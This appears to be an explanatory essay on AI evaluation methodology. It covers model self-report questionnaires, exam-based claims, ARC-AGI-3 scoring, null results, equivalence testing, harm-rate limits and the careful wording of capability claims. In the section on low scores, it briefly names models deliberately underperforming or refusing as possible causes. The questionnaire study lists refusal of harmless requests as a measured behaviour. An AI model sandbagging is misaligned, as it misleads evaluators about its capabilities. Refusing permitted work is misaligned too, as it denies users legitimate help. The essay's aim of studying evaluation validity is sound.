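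The letters are weaker evidence because some of the apparent sexism comes from English grammar. Jung and colleagues counted stereotyped words, and their list of "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". As a result, a letter scores for "her work" but not for "his work".

All of these questionnaires came from human psychology, so their questions may have been the wrong ones for models. Contreras (2026) tested that explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five stable factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts from the same models, and 151 people rated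 a sample of them on the same five properties.

On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because they correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models. The gap was clearest for guardedness, the property people rated most reliably, where the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

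Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, about 71% of the maximum that noise in the ratings allowed. But with 25 models, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-described verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who used one model to check another's self-description could easily be reassured without good reason.

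More specific questions can predict a model's behaviour better than broad personality questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the Big Five with questions about one behaviour. They asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a certain card game, rather than whether it was cautious. They tested 11 models, each under 54 combinations of settings and prompts, and calculated how well a model's answers predicted its own behaviour across those conditions. They ran the questions and the task in the same conversation in one version and in separate conversations in the other.

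| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias in word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average correlation for the first three behaviours in the same conversation was 0.40, close to the roughly 0.47 found between people's intentions and actions. Including implicit bias lowers the average to 0.25, but Kocielnik and colleagues leave it out because they expected a negative link there, as studies of people sometimes find. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 for the first three behaviours. Such weak results are partly expected, since broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour in people either.

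The right-hand column is the relevant one for predicting what a deployed model will do, because users don't start by giving the model a questionnaire. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive overall link between answers and behaviour when these were tested in separate conversations. The sycophancy results show why the others did not. A model that had just written that it would stand its ground acted on those words when it could still see them, but the effect disappeared in a new conversation without them. Giving the models characters made their answers more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

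### Should AI models have their own tests?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build new ones for AI. They compare using human tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead. A human test consists of questions and a statistical model fitted to people's answers, and without that model the score has no agreed meaning. They would base new tests on the ways AI systems actually differ, which may not include anything like anxiety, and calibrate the tests on AI systems. They also see an advantage over psychology, since researchers can change a model's training data and see how its scores change.

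This argument goes further than the one from design purpose because it rests on missing evidence. It is very persuasive for questionnaires. An answer to "I stay calm under pressure" is useful only if it reveals something about behaviour outside the questionnaire, and models' answers mostly haven't.

Exams are different because a correct answer is itself an example of the ability in question. If a model solves 90 of 100 new tax problems, the score supports the claim that it will do well on more problems of that kind, however it reached its answers. This claim requires a fair sample of unleaked questions, but not measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues accept something close to this. They grant that comparing models with people on human tests can offer insights into capabilities and that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they object to inferring a human trait such as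 intelligence from the scores.

Building a test for models doesn't guarantee that it works, either. Contreras' questionnaire met the position paper's requirements for choosing properties and calibrating on models, but four of its five factors still had almost no relation to what people saw the models do. A defender could fairly reply that a principled test would have to pass that check against behaviour before anyone used it, but then the check would provide most of the evidence that the test works, and a human test that passed it would be just as good.

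Sühr, Dorner and colleagues expect readers to take "machine intelligence" in its human sense, as Freiesleben expects them to take "reasoning", so they want any test of it to correlate strongly with indicators of the human trait. This is in tension with the rest of their proposal, because researchers who want to use such words can't do without human tests entirely. A test calibrated on this year's models may also not suit next year's, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

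### Passing the exam and doing the job

Suppose a company announces that its model has passed the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise. If the questions were new to the model and the graders marked its answers as they would any other candidate's, the company can say that the model answers bar exam questions well enough to pass.

The claim that a model is "better than most lawyers" is harder to support, even when it only refers to exam questions. OpenAI put GPT-4 at around the 90th percentile of bar exam candidates. In 2024, the legal scholar Eric Martínez pointed out that this figure seemed to come from a sitting where many candidates had failed the exam before. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile when compared only with people who passed.

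The claim that the model can do a lawyer's job depends on skills the exam doesn't test. In the practical part, candidates receive a client's file and a small library of the relevant law, so they don't have to find cases. This omission is reasonable for people, since most candidates have spent three years at law school and few would invent a court ruling. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned in 2025 for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. One incident doesn't show how often models do this, and nothing suggests that an exam score had persuaded the lawyers to trust the system. But a model that tends to invent cases could still pass, because the exam supplies the real ones.

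Medicine has better evidence that people's licensing scores are related to how well they practice. In a 2014 study of heart patients in Pennsylvania hospitals, John Norcini and colleagues found that foreign-trained doctors with higher scores on part of the US licensing exam had slightly lower death rates among their patients. All of those doctors had attended medical school and talked to hundreds of patients. The study measured the relationship between scores and patient deaths only among people with that background, not for a system that has only the exam answers in common with them.

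In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some people could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models' scores on questions in the style of the medical licensing exam did not predict these failures.

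A medical exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results. The people in the trial often left out something important, and a doctor's job includes asking for it. Still, the trial doesn't prove that the models were worse than doctors at asking for missing information, since no participants talked to a doctor. The participants were also acting out scenarios and weren't actually ill, and the models date from 2024, so current ones may ask better questions.

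Models have done much better on other parts of the job. Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that a reasoning model from OpenAI did at least as well as experienced physicians at diagnosing emergency patients from their hospital records. This is far better evidence about diagnosis than an exam score, because the cases were real and the records were as untidy as usual. However, the study didn't test whether the model could take a history from a frightened patient.

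Hospitals have a senior colleague check the work of newly qualified doctors, even though those doctors have passed the medical licensing exam. A hospital that wants to use a model that has passed the exam for clinical work could have its work checked in the same way.

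## What low scores and null results show

In Andrew Bean and colleagues' medical trial, people who consulted language models did far worse than the same models did when given the scenarios directly. The models could work out what was wrong with the patients, though the people's results alone might have suggested otherwise.

A success is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one. If a model solves a new problem without a leaked answer or a lucky guess, it can solve that problem in that configuration, even if it fails later. A failure may be caused by a lack of ability, but it may also be caused by the prompt, the tools, the time allowed or the marking.

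This asymmetry doesn't affect predictions about the same configuration. If a model solves only 30% of 200 exercises chosen at random from the university's linear algebra bank, it will probably solve about 30% of the rest under the same conditions. That is a good reason not to use the model for answer keys, but it doesn't show that the model can't do linear algebra.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

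Before anyone turns "the model did not do this" into "the model cannot do this", they have to rule out several other explanations:

- **The task was faulty.** A model that failed one of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified may still have written good code.
- **The marking was wrong.** Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, took one model's answers to GSM8K's word problems and changed only the rule for picking the final answer out of the text. Accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%.
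- **The prompt was unclear,** or it asked for an answer in a format that the model handles badly.
- **The model lacked a tool or a memory feature** that it would have in normal use.
- **The effort setting was too low.** On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.
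- **The model had too few attempts.** A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time.
- **The model held back,** either by refusing or by deliberately underperforming.

Ruling out other explanations for a low score doesn't prove inability, although each well-designed attempt that fails makes inability more likely. A claim of inability is much stronger when it has a reason apart from the score. For example, a model that accepts only text can't read a photograph of an X-ray, however good the prompt is. Most claims about what models can't do have no such reason.

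### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently an agent learns something new. Each environment is a turn-based game on a grid of coloured cells, and players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that four leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% in March 2026, while humans could solve 100% of the environments.

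These scores are not the share of games solved. A completed level earns

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the number for a typical person who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops a model at five times as many, which would earn 4%, and later levels count for more than earlier ones.

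The models tested in March did fail, although a scoring rule this strict could also make slow success look like failure. A model that finished every level just before the cut-off would have scored about 4%. The top score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A model would get roughly that score for finishing only the easy first level, at the human pace, in four of the 55 test games.

ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished, which is why the human figure is 100%. Failed attempts don't matter for showing that people can solve the games, but ARC Prize tests each model configuration in a single run. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The gap between people and models in March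 was enormous, but comparing 100% with under 1% exaggerates it.

Evidence in March also suggested that some failures came from the setup. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% in ARC Prize's normal test setup and 97.1% with extra software that researchers had designed for ARC-AGI-3. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could perceive the grid and use the controls. ARC Prize keeps such results off its official leaderboard because people had put their own strategies into the software. This is reasonable, since the model may have needed those strategies to learn the game. Still, the 0.0% on the first game doesn't show that the game was beyond the model under all conditions.

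OpenAI's change in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as human help. ARC Prize's standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too when it gave GPT-6 Astra the same kind of settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

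ARC Prize now reports two results, which it says measure different things. The standard setup compares models given the same minimal interface, where each must decide what to write down. The adapted setup measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these ARC Prize figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

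The 100% score supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with those features, can work out unfamiliar games of this kind and finish them in about as few actions as a typical successful person. A model can't reach 100% without finishing every level. The score is only weak evidence of how the model would do on less well-defined problems, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence.

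The 70.3% supports comparisons with other models on the standard setup, and it is the better guide for a developer who plans to use the model through a similarly bare interface. It doesn't show that 30% of the games are too hard for the model, because the 100% rules that out. It also doesn't show that the model left games unfinished, since finishing every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would also give about 70%. Unfinished games are the more likely explanation, though, because ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

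Comparing scores across the two setups exaggerates the rate of progress. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the first figure comes from the standard setup and the second matches the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. So about 55 of the 92 points gained came with the setup unchanged, which is still a very large increase for two months.

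In March it was fair to write that leading models did not solve these games on the standard setup. The claim that language models can't learn new games went beyond the evidence, and later models proved it wrong. Because those were different models, their success doesn't show that the March models could also learn new games.

### When 160 attempts fail

Letting many people try a task is one way to rule out a bad method as the cause of a low score. Researchers submitted 160 models to the Fragile Families Challenge, which invited them to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. They worked from a survey of more than 4,200 American families, many of them poor, using answers collected from the child's birth to age nine.

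The score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the model}}{\text{mean squared error of guessing the average}}$$

so perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every child scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for being laid off from a job. A score of 0.19 means that the squared error was 19% lower than for guessing the average. The typical size of an error, its square root, was only 10% lower.

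Freiesleben and Zezulka list two conditions for concluding from the low scores that life outcomes are unpredictable, beyond the usual ones for applying a score more widely. First, the models must be varied enough, and have enough data to learn from, for the best of them to come close to the best possible prediction from these survey answers. Second, the low scores must not be due to missing information, poor measurement or a badly defined outcome.

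The challenge partly met the first condition, because the submissions covered the main methods of the time. But for grades, the models had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and only 2,121 children to learn from. More submissions could not have helped with the second condition, because every participant used the same survey, and whatever it left out was missing from all 160 models.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, make this distinction exact by splitting the error in two:

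$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - \hat f(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2]$$

Here $Y$ is a child's grade average, $X$ is the set of survey answers and $\hat f(X)$ is the prediction. The variance term is the irreducible error, which is how much grades vary among children whose answers are identical. The other term is the learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for such children. Better methods or data from more children can reduce the learning error. The irreducible error changes only if the task does, for example if the survey asks more questions or asks them later.

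Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the survey had missed. A boy they call Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. That was for a term when he took online classes in the basement and often played video games instead, which no survey at age nine could have recorded. Lola, who did much better than predicted, had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning when she was young. A survey could have asked about that. Hennessey, who did much worse than predicted, had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

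These explanations rely on hindsight, since plenty of children who play video games get good grades. The interviews also can't show how much of the total error each kind of cause produced. But they weaken the claim that grades are unpredictable in principle, because the facts about Lola and Hennessey already existed at the time of the survey, which could have recorded them.

Some other life outcomes are also easier to predict. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their 40s that reached 0.53 for hourly wages on the same measure. They therefore reject the broad claim and keep a narrower one, that predictions from the data people usually have will probably be poor, especially for young people from marginalised groups. The narrower claim is still useful. A city thinking of buying software to flag nine-year-olds who will later struggle at school needs to know that 160 serious attempts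 with unusually rich data did badly, even if prediction is possible in principle.

### Old models and claims about "AI"

Claims about what AI can't do also depend on which AI the researchers tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September) audited papers that had tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. In the 12,668 papers that allowed the comparison, the best model tested was a median of 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time.

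The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, made by Epoch AI. Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models are meaningful. The median gap was about a third larger than the 7.9-point difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and its later Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9).

There is good evidence that papers lag behind, but the estimated size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that tests with no stated date took place 180 days before publication, which gives a median gap of 10.45 points. The median falls to 3.83 if they assume a year instead, and rises to 14.84 if they assume no delay. Among the 746 papers that did state a date and had a scored model, the median was 3.52. Researchers who record their test dates may be more careful about choosing models, so 3.52 could be too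 low for the rest.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models as a class instead of about the models tested. They used a language model to classify the abstracts and corrected its results using 231 papers that two people had coded by hand.

The age of the tested model matters more when the result is a failure. If an old model passes a test, a more capable model will probably pass too, but if the old model fails, the newer one might pass or fail. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. Readers often can't judge this themselves, because many papers leave out how the model was set up. Among papers with full text available that covered models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

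In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the AI researcher Samuel Bowman argued that researchers tired of hype had begun to overstate the failures of language systems, sometimes by citing old results as if they applied to current models. For example, a 2017 study found that adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage made reading systems answer questions wrongly. Later papers kept citing this as a weakness of current systems, although newer models did much better. Bowman was concerned partly because people who underestimate a technology will be badly prepared for the harm it can do.

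### "We found no difference"

Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions about AI tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones. They found no clear difference. They estimated that negative papers tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. The null result is informative because the interval is narrow. If negative papers do test more outdated models, the difference is probably tiny.

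Many reports of "no difference" don't include such an interval. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its parameters with less precision, and then announce that it performs as well as the original. In August 2026 Singh published an audit of 17 such claims, 16 of which were eligible under its rules. None of the 16 came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with item-level results for the tasks behind the claim. Five came with too little information for a reader to assess the numbers. Singh calls the claims unsupported by the reported evidence, but doesn't call any of them false.

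Suppose the university compresses the model that solved 148 of its 200 exercises, and the compressed version solves 147. It fails 13 exercises that the original solved and solves 12 that the original missed. An ordinary statistical test finds no significant difference, but the 90% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 4.6 percentage points to a gain of about 3.6. If the university can accept a loss of at most two points, it doesn't yet know whether the compressed model is good enough.

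An equivalence test starts from the largest acceptable difference, or margin. The university would conclude that the models are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval fell within two points of zero on either side. The number of exercises needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, d}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $d$ is the share of exercises that one model solves and the other doesn't. With $d$ at 12.5% and $m$ at two points, the university needs about 1,930 exercises. Even then it has only an 80% chance of passing the test if the models are truly equal, and if they differ slightly it needs more.

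An equivalence test also removes the incentive to use too few questions. In an ordinary test for a difference, a developer who uses fewer questions is less likely to find one, and so more likely to be able to report that there is none. Using fewer questions makes that claim harder to justify with an equivalence test.

Models with equal scores can also differ in which questions they get right. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions. The two had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those. A lecturer who had checked the original model's answer key would have to check the compressed model's key too, even if both models scored 74%.

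### "We found no harm"

Suppose a company gives its customer service agent 100 test conversations and finds no harmful outcome in any of them. The harm rate in use could still be about 3%. If each conversation independently has probability $p$ of going wrong, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

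$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

Statisticians call the shortcut for calculating this limit the rule of three, because the limit is close to $3/n$ when $n$ conversations produce no harmful outcomes. The true rate may be far lower than 3%, or even zero, but 100 conversations can't show that. At 3%, an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month would cause harm in about 300 of them. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 conversations without a harmful outcome.

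The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, and test conversations often aren't. If the company wrote ten scenarios and reworded each one ten times, it may have little more than ten independent trials, and the limit for ten is about 26%. The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every harmful outcome. If they miss half, the limit for 100 conversations doubles to about 6%.

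The test conversations must also resemble those in actual use. Customers who want to misuse the agent will choose their requests deliberately and keep trying until one works. A low average rate of harm is a poor guide to how long that would take.

A developer testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon hopes for a low score, so it has less reason to look for the prompt, tool or effort setting that would raise it. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard to make the model succeed as a determined attacker would.

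### High averages and dependable performance

A high average score does not mean that the model will get each case right. One success shows that a model can do a task, but not that it will succeed again.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if a model got it right consistently, across repeated tries and slightly different versions.

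Two models that both average 97% can have very different patterns of error. One might always fail the same 3% of questions and get the rest right, so a user could learn to avoid those questions and trust the model with the others. Another might have a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, and would then get a given question right ten times in a row only 74% of the time. Anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised needs to know which kind it is, and a single run through the questions can't show that.

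Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on weak spots, and the 86% doesn't estimate how dependable the models are in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with errors on text. A firm that wants a model to read photographed invoices should therefore test it on several photographs of the same invoice, and shouldn't expect a higher effort setting to fix the mistakes.

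## How to word a claim so that it matches its evidence

Suppose a firm tests a model on three photographs of each of 200 invoices from last year, and the model finds the correct total in all three photographs for 188 of the invoices. The firm's accountant could tell the manager who decides whether to use the model that it "is 94% accurate", that it "can process invoices", or that it "still makes mistakes and can't be trusted with money". The manager would probably act differently on each claim, although all three are based on the same result.

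### The parts of a claim

A well-scoped claim has up to eight parts.

| Part | The accountant's version |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The September version of the model, at its default settings, with no other software |
| Task population | All the invoices the firm received last year, from which the accountant drew 200 at random |
| Conditions | Three phone photographs of each invoice, where success means the right total on all three |
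| Result with uncertainty | 188 of 200, or 94% (95% interval about 90% to 97%) |
| Comparison | The firm's clerks got 196 of the same 200 right |
| Inference | The model will do about as well on new invoices from the same suppliers |
| Evidence for the inference | It got 47 of 50 right in a fresh batch from October |
| Nearest tempting claim that lacks support | It can approve payments |

The accountant can fit most of this into a short paragraph: "In September the model read the total correctly on 188 of 200 invoices from last year, and our clerks did so on 196. The model did about as well on a fresh batch in October, so we expect similar results on new invoices from the same suppliers. We haven't tested whether it detects forged or duplicate invoices, so it shouldn't approve payments." The settings and the interval can go in a note underneath.

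The comparison with the clerks most affects how to interpret the result. The model made 12 mistakes and the clerks made four, although their accuracy rates of 94% and 98% sound close. The October batch is the sort of evidence that belongs in a test's validation history, but it is limited because 47 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 85%.

Naming a claim that the test doesn't support is useful even if a careful reader could work it out. The person who ran the test usually knows which mistake readers are likely to make, and can prevent it with one sentence.

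*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a shorter template for the measurement itself, the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In the invoice example, the amount is a share, the concept is reading the total correctly, the instances are the 200 invoices, and the population is all the invoices the firm received last year.

The template extends work by two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier, on defining concepts before measuring them. Critics of AI evaluation had already asked for similar care in defining words like "stereotyping". Chouldechova and colleagues want the same care with the amount, the instances and the population. Suppose a search assistant produces stereotypes in 30% of its answers to testers who try to provoke them, but in 0.2% of its answers to ordinary users. Both figures can be correct,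 but a company that wants to know what its users see will overestimate the rate 150 times over if it measures only the provoked answers.

The template covers about half of the parts in the table. Chouldechova and colleagues state that it gives no guidance on how to interpret a measurement or what to decide based on it. For example, they describe evaluating a tutoring system's mathematical reasoning by its average performance on questions from the Korean university entrance exam. The average and the exam fit the template, but inferring reasoning ability from the score requires separate evidence.

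### What published results leave out

Readers of public benchmark results often can't fill in even the configuration. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other public sources into one database, which covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

One study examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the study required only two such settings. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9% of the combinations, and the maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the outside evaluators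 supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

Reuel and colleagues also checked each benchmark against a list of 28 pieces of information, including its goals, its intended uses and its known limitations. The median benchmark provided 10.7% of them.

These figures describe only what is in the database. Some of the missing settings may be in an appendix that nobody extracted. A few fields were almost certain to be empty, such as a new optional one where developers can say whether a benchmark is still in use. Still, someone who looks up a score on a leaderboard is missing much the same information.

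Outsiders rarely repeat a result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the gaps on short tests may be due to chance, but others probably come from unpublished settings.

### A ladder of wording

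The verb in a claim determines how much evidence it needs.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "scored 94% on this test" | Correct marking and a record of the configuration |
| "performs well on tasks like these" | A fair sample of sound tasks that the model hasn't seen, and a standard for "well" |
| "this score predicts how well it will do the job" | Scores and job results for a good number of similar models, and the typical size of the error |
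| "has the ability" | Evidence that the score reflects that ability and not a different one |

The claim that a model "scored 94%" on a test describes one past occasion, so it can hardly be wrong unless someone made a mistake in running or marking the test. The claim that the model "performs well on tasks like these" also covers tasks it hasn't been tested on. It depends on an unstated standard for "well" too, because 94% accuracy is good for sorting invoices into folders but poor for paying them.

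A prediction should come with its error. Time-horizon benchmarks, for example, measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long human experts would need for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls these benchmarks "inexact predictors of performance" because models struggle with some tasks that take people little time, but easily complete others that people find hard. AISI uses them to follow trends, a purpose that can tolerate a good deal of error.

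"Has the ability" needs the most. Salaudeen and colleagues ask of the olympiad problems whether they capture all the components of reasoning and only those components. ("Can" is ambiguous here. "It can solve this problem" needs one honest success, while "it can do mathematics" is a claim about a general ability.)

Evidence can support a claim about prediction without supporting a claim about similar tasks or about ability. If scores on the employer's block test predict performance in a job that has nothing to do with blocks, "predicts" is the right word, and both "performs well on tasks like these" and "has the ability" would be wrong.

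### GPQA and "graduate-level reasoning"

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) is a guide for policymakers by four of the researchers who wrote "Measurement to Meaning". It gives three questions to ask of any claim about an AI system: what exactly is the claim, what did someone test, and do the two match? Its main example is GPQA, the multiple-choice science test that people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning.

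Suppose a model correctly answers 178 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, and its developer announces that it "reasons at graduate level". The claim is too broad for this evidence, because the model only had to choose one of four answers to each question. Graduate students also have to design experiments, make sense of papers that disagree, and come up with answers nobody has listed for them.

The list of options matters more than it seems to. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then asks again with four options: London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first question will get the second one right. (Batalis is a biochemist who wrote the piece with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.)

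It would be just as wrong to write that the model "has only shown that it can pass a quiz". Non-specialists do badly on these questions, so a score of 90% takes a lot of specialist knowledge, a good method of working things out, or both. A version that matches the evidence might be:

> Without tools, the model correctly answered 178 of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond (90%, 95% interval about 85% to 93%). It also correctly answered 52 of 60 new questions that our scientists wrote in the same format. We expect it to correctly answer most graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. We have not tested whether it can plan or criticise research.

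Without the 60 new questions, the developer should stop after the first sentence, because GPQA has been online since 2023 and may be in the model's training data.

### A safety score that rises with size

Suppose a developer trains a larger version of its model and changes nothing else. On a safety benchmark of 500 household hazards, such as petrol stored next to a boiler, the larger version recognises 430 and the smaller one 385. The developer writes that the larger version "is safer".

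The test can't provide the discriminant evidence that Salaudeen and colleagues ask for, because it can't separate caution from general knowledge. The larger model has more knowledge of petrol and boilers, so it would have recognised more hazards even if it were no more cautious.

The gain counts even if it is only a gain in capability, because a family that asks about the petrol gets a warning it would not have got from the smaller model.

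> The larger model recognised 430 of the 500 hazards, up from the old model's 385 (a gain of 9 points, 95% interval about 6 to 12). We would have expected a gain of about 8 points from its improvement on capability benchmarks. It misses fewer household hazards than the old model. We have no evidence that it is more cautious in other ways, and we did not test whether it would help someone create a hazard.

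The interval assumes that the larger model recognised 60 hazards that the smaller one missed, and missed 15 that the smaller one recognised. If the developer had also added safety training and wanted to claim credit for its effect, the developer would need one of the tests for a specific gain, such as comparing two copies at matched ability.

### Spotting errors in written protocols

Some biology evaluations take published laboratory protocols, add errors to them and ask a model to find the errors. Batalis points out that finding these errors is not direct evidence that a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment, though the two abilities may overlap.

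In the test, the text contains an error. But when an experiment fails, the protocol may be correct and the cause may be an enzyme that was left out of the freezer over a weekend. The person asking may not have noticed this, or may not think to mention it.

Suppose a model finds the added error in 82 of 100 protocols. "The model can troubleshoot experiments" overstates the result. "The model can proofread, which has no bearing on biological risk" understates it, because recognizing that an incubation temperature is ten degrees too high requires knowledge of roughly what the temperature should be, and that knowledge would be useful in a real laboratory.

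> When we added an error to each of 100 published protocols, the model found it in 82. It also reported an error in 9 of 100 protocols we had not changed. The model can recognise many mistakes in written procedures. This may make it useful when a real experiment fails, but we have not tested that. The result is a good reason to test the model next on records of failed experiments whose causes are known.

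The 100 unaltered protocols are there because a model that complained about everything would find every added error.

### What "state of the art" implies

Many papers call a system "state of the art" instead of wording a specific comparison. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the phrase often appeared in more than 30% of a major AI conference's abstracts between 2021 and 2025.

Readers may take the phrase to mean that a system has the best average score, that its lead is large enough to matter, that it wins on most tasks, and that its lead would survive a small change in the set of tasks. Researchers usually check only the average. Oh checked the rest on ten benchmarks from public leaderboards, by comparing the top models (20 on most of the benchmarks) in pairs. The model with the better average passed if it met three conditions:

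- It won on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its average lead was more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences.
- Nobody could reverse the order by removing 20% of the tasks or fewer.

Suppose model A beats model B by 20 points on one task and by 1 point on three others, and loses by 1 point on the remaining six. A's average lead is 1.7 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 6.5, so the lead is about 0.26 standard deviations and passes. But A won only four of the ten tasks, and without the 20-point win it would be behind. A report can accurately say that A has the higher average, but whether A is the better model depends almost entirely on how much the reader cares about that one task.

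The share of pairs that failed at least one condition ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a set of forecasting problems. Oh summarises this as more than half of top-model comparisons failing, and the counts for the ten benchmarks add up to 891 of 1,702 pairs, or 52%.

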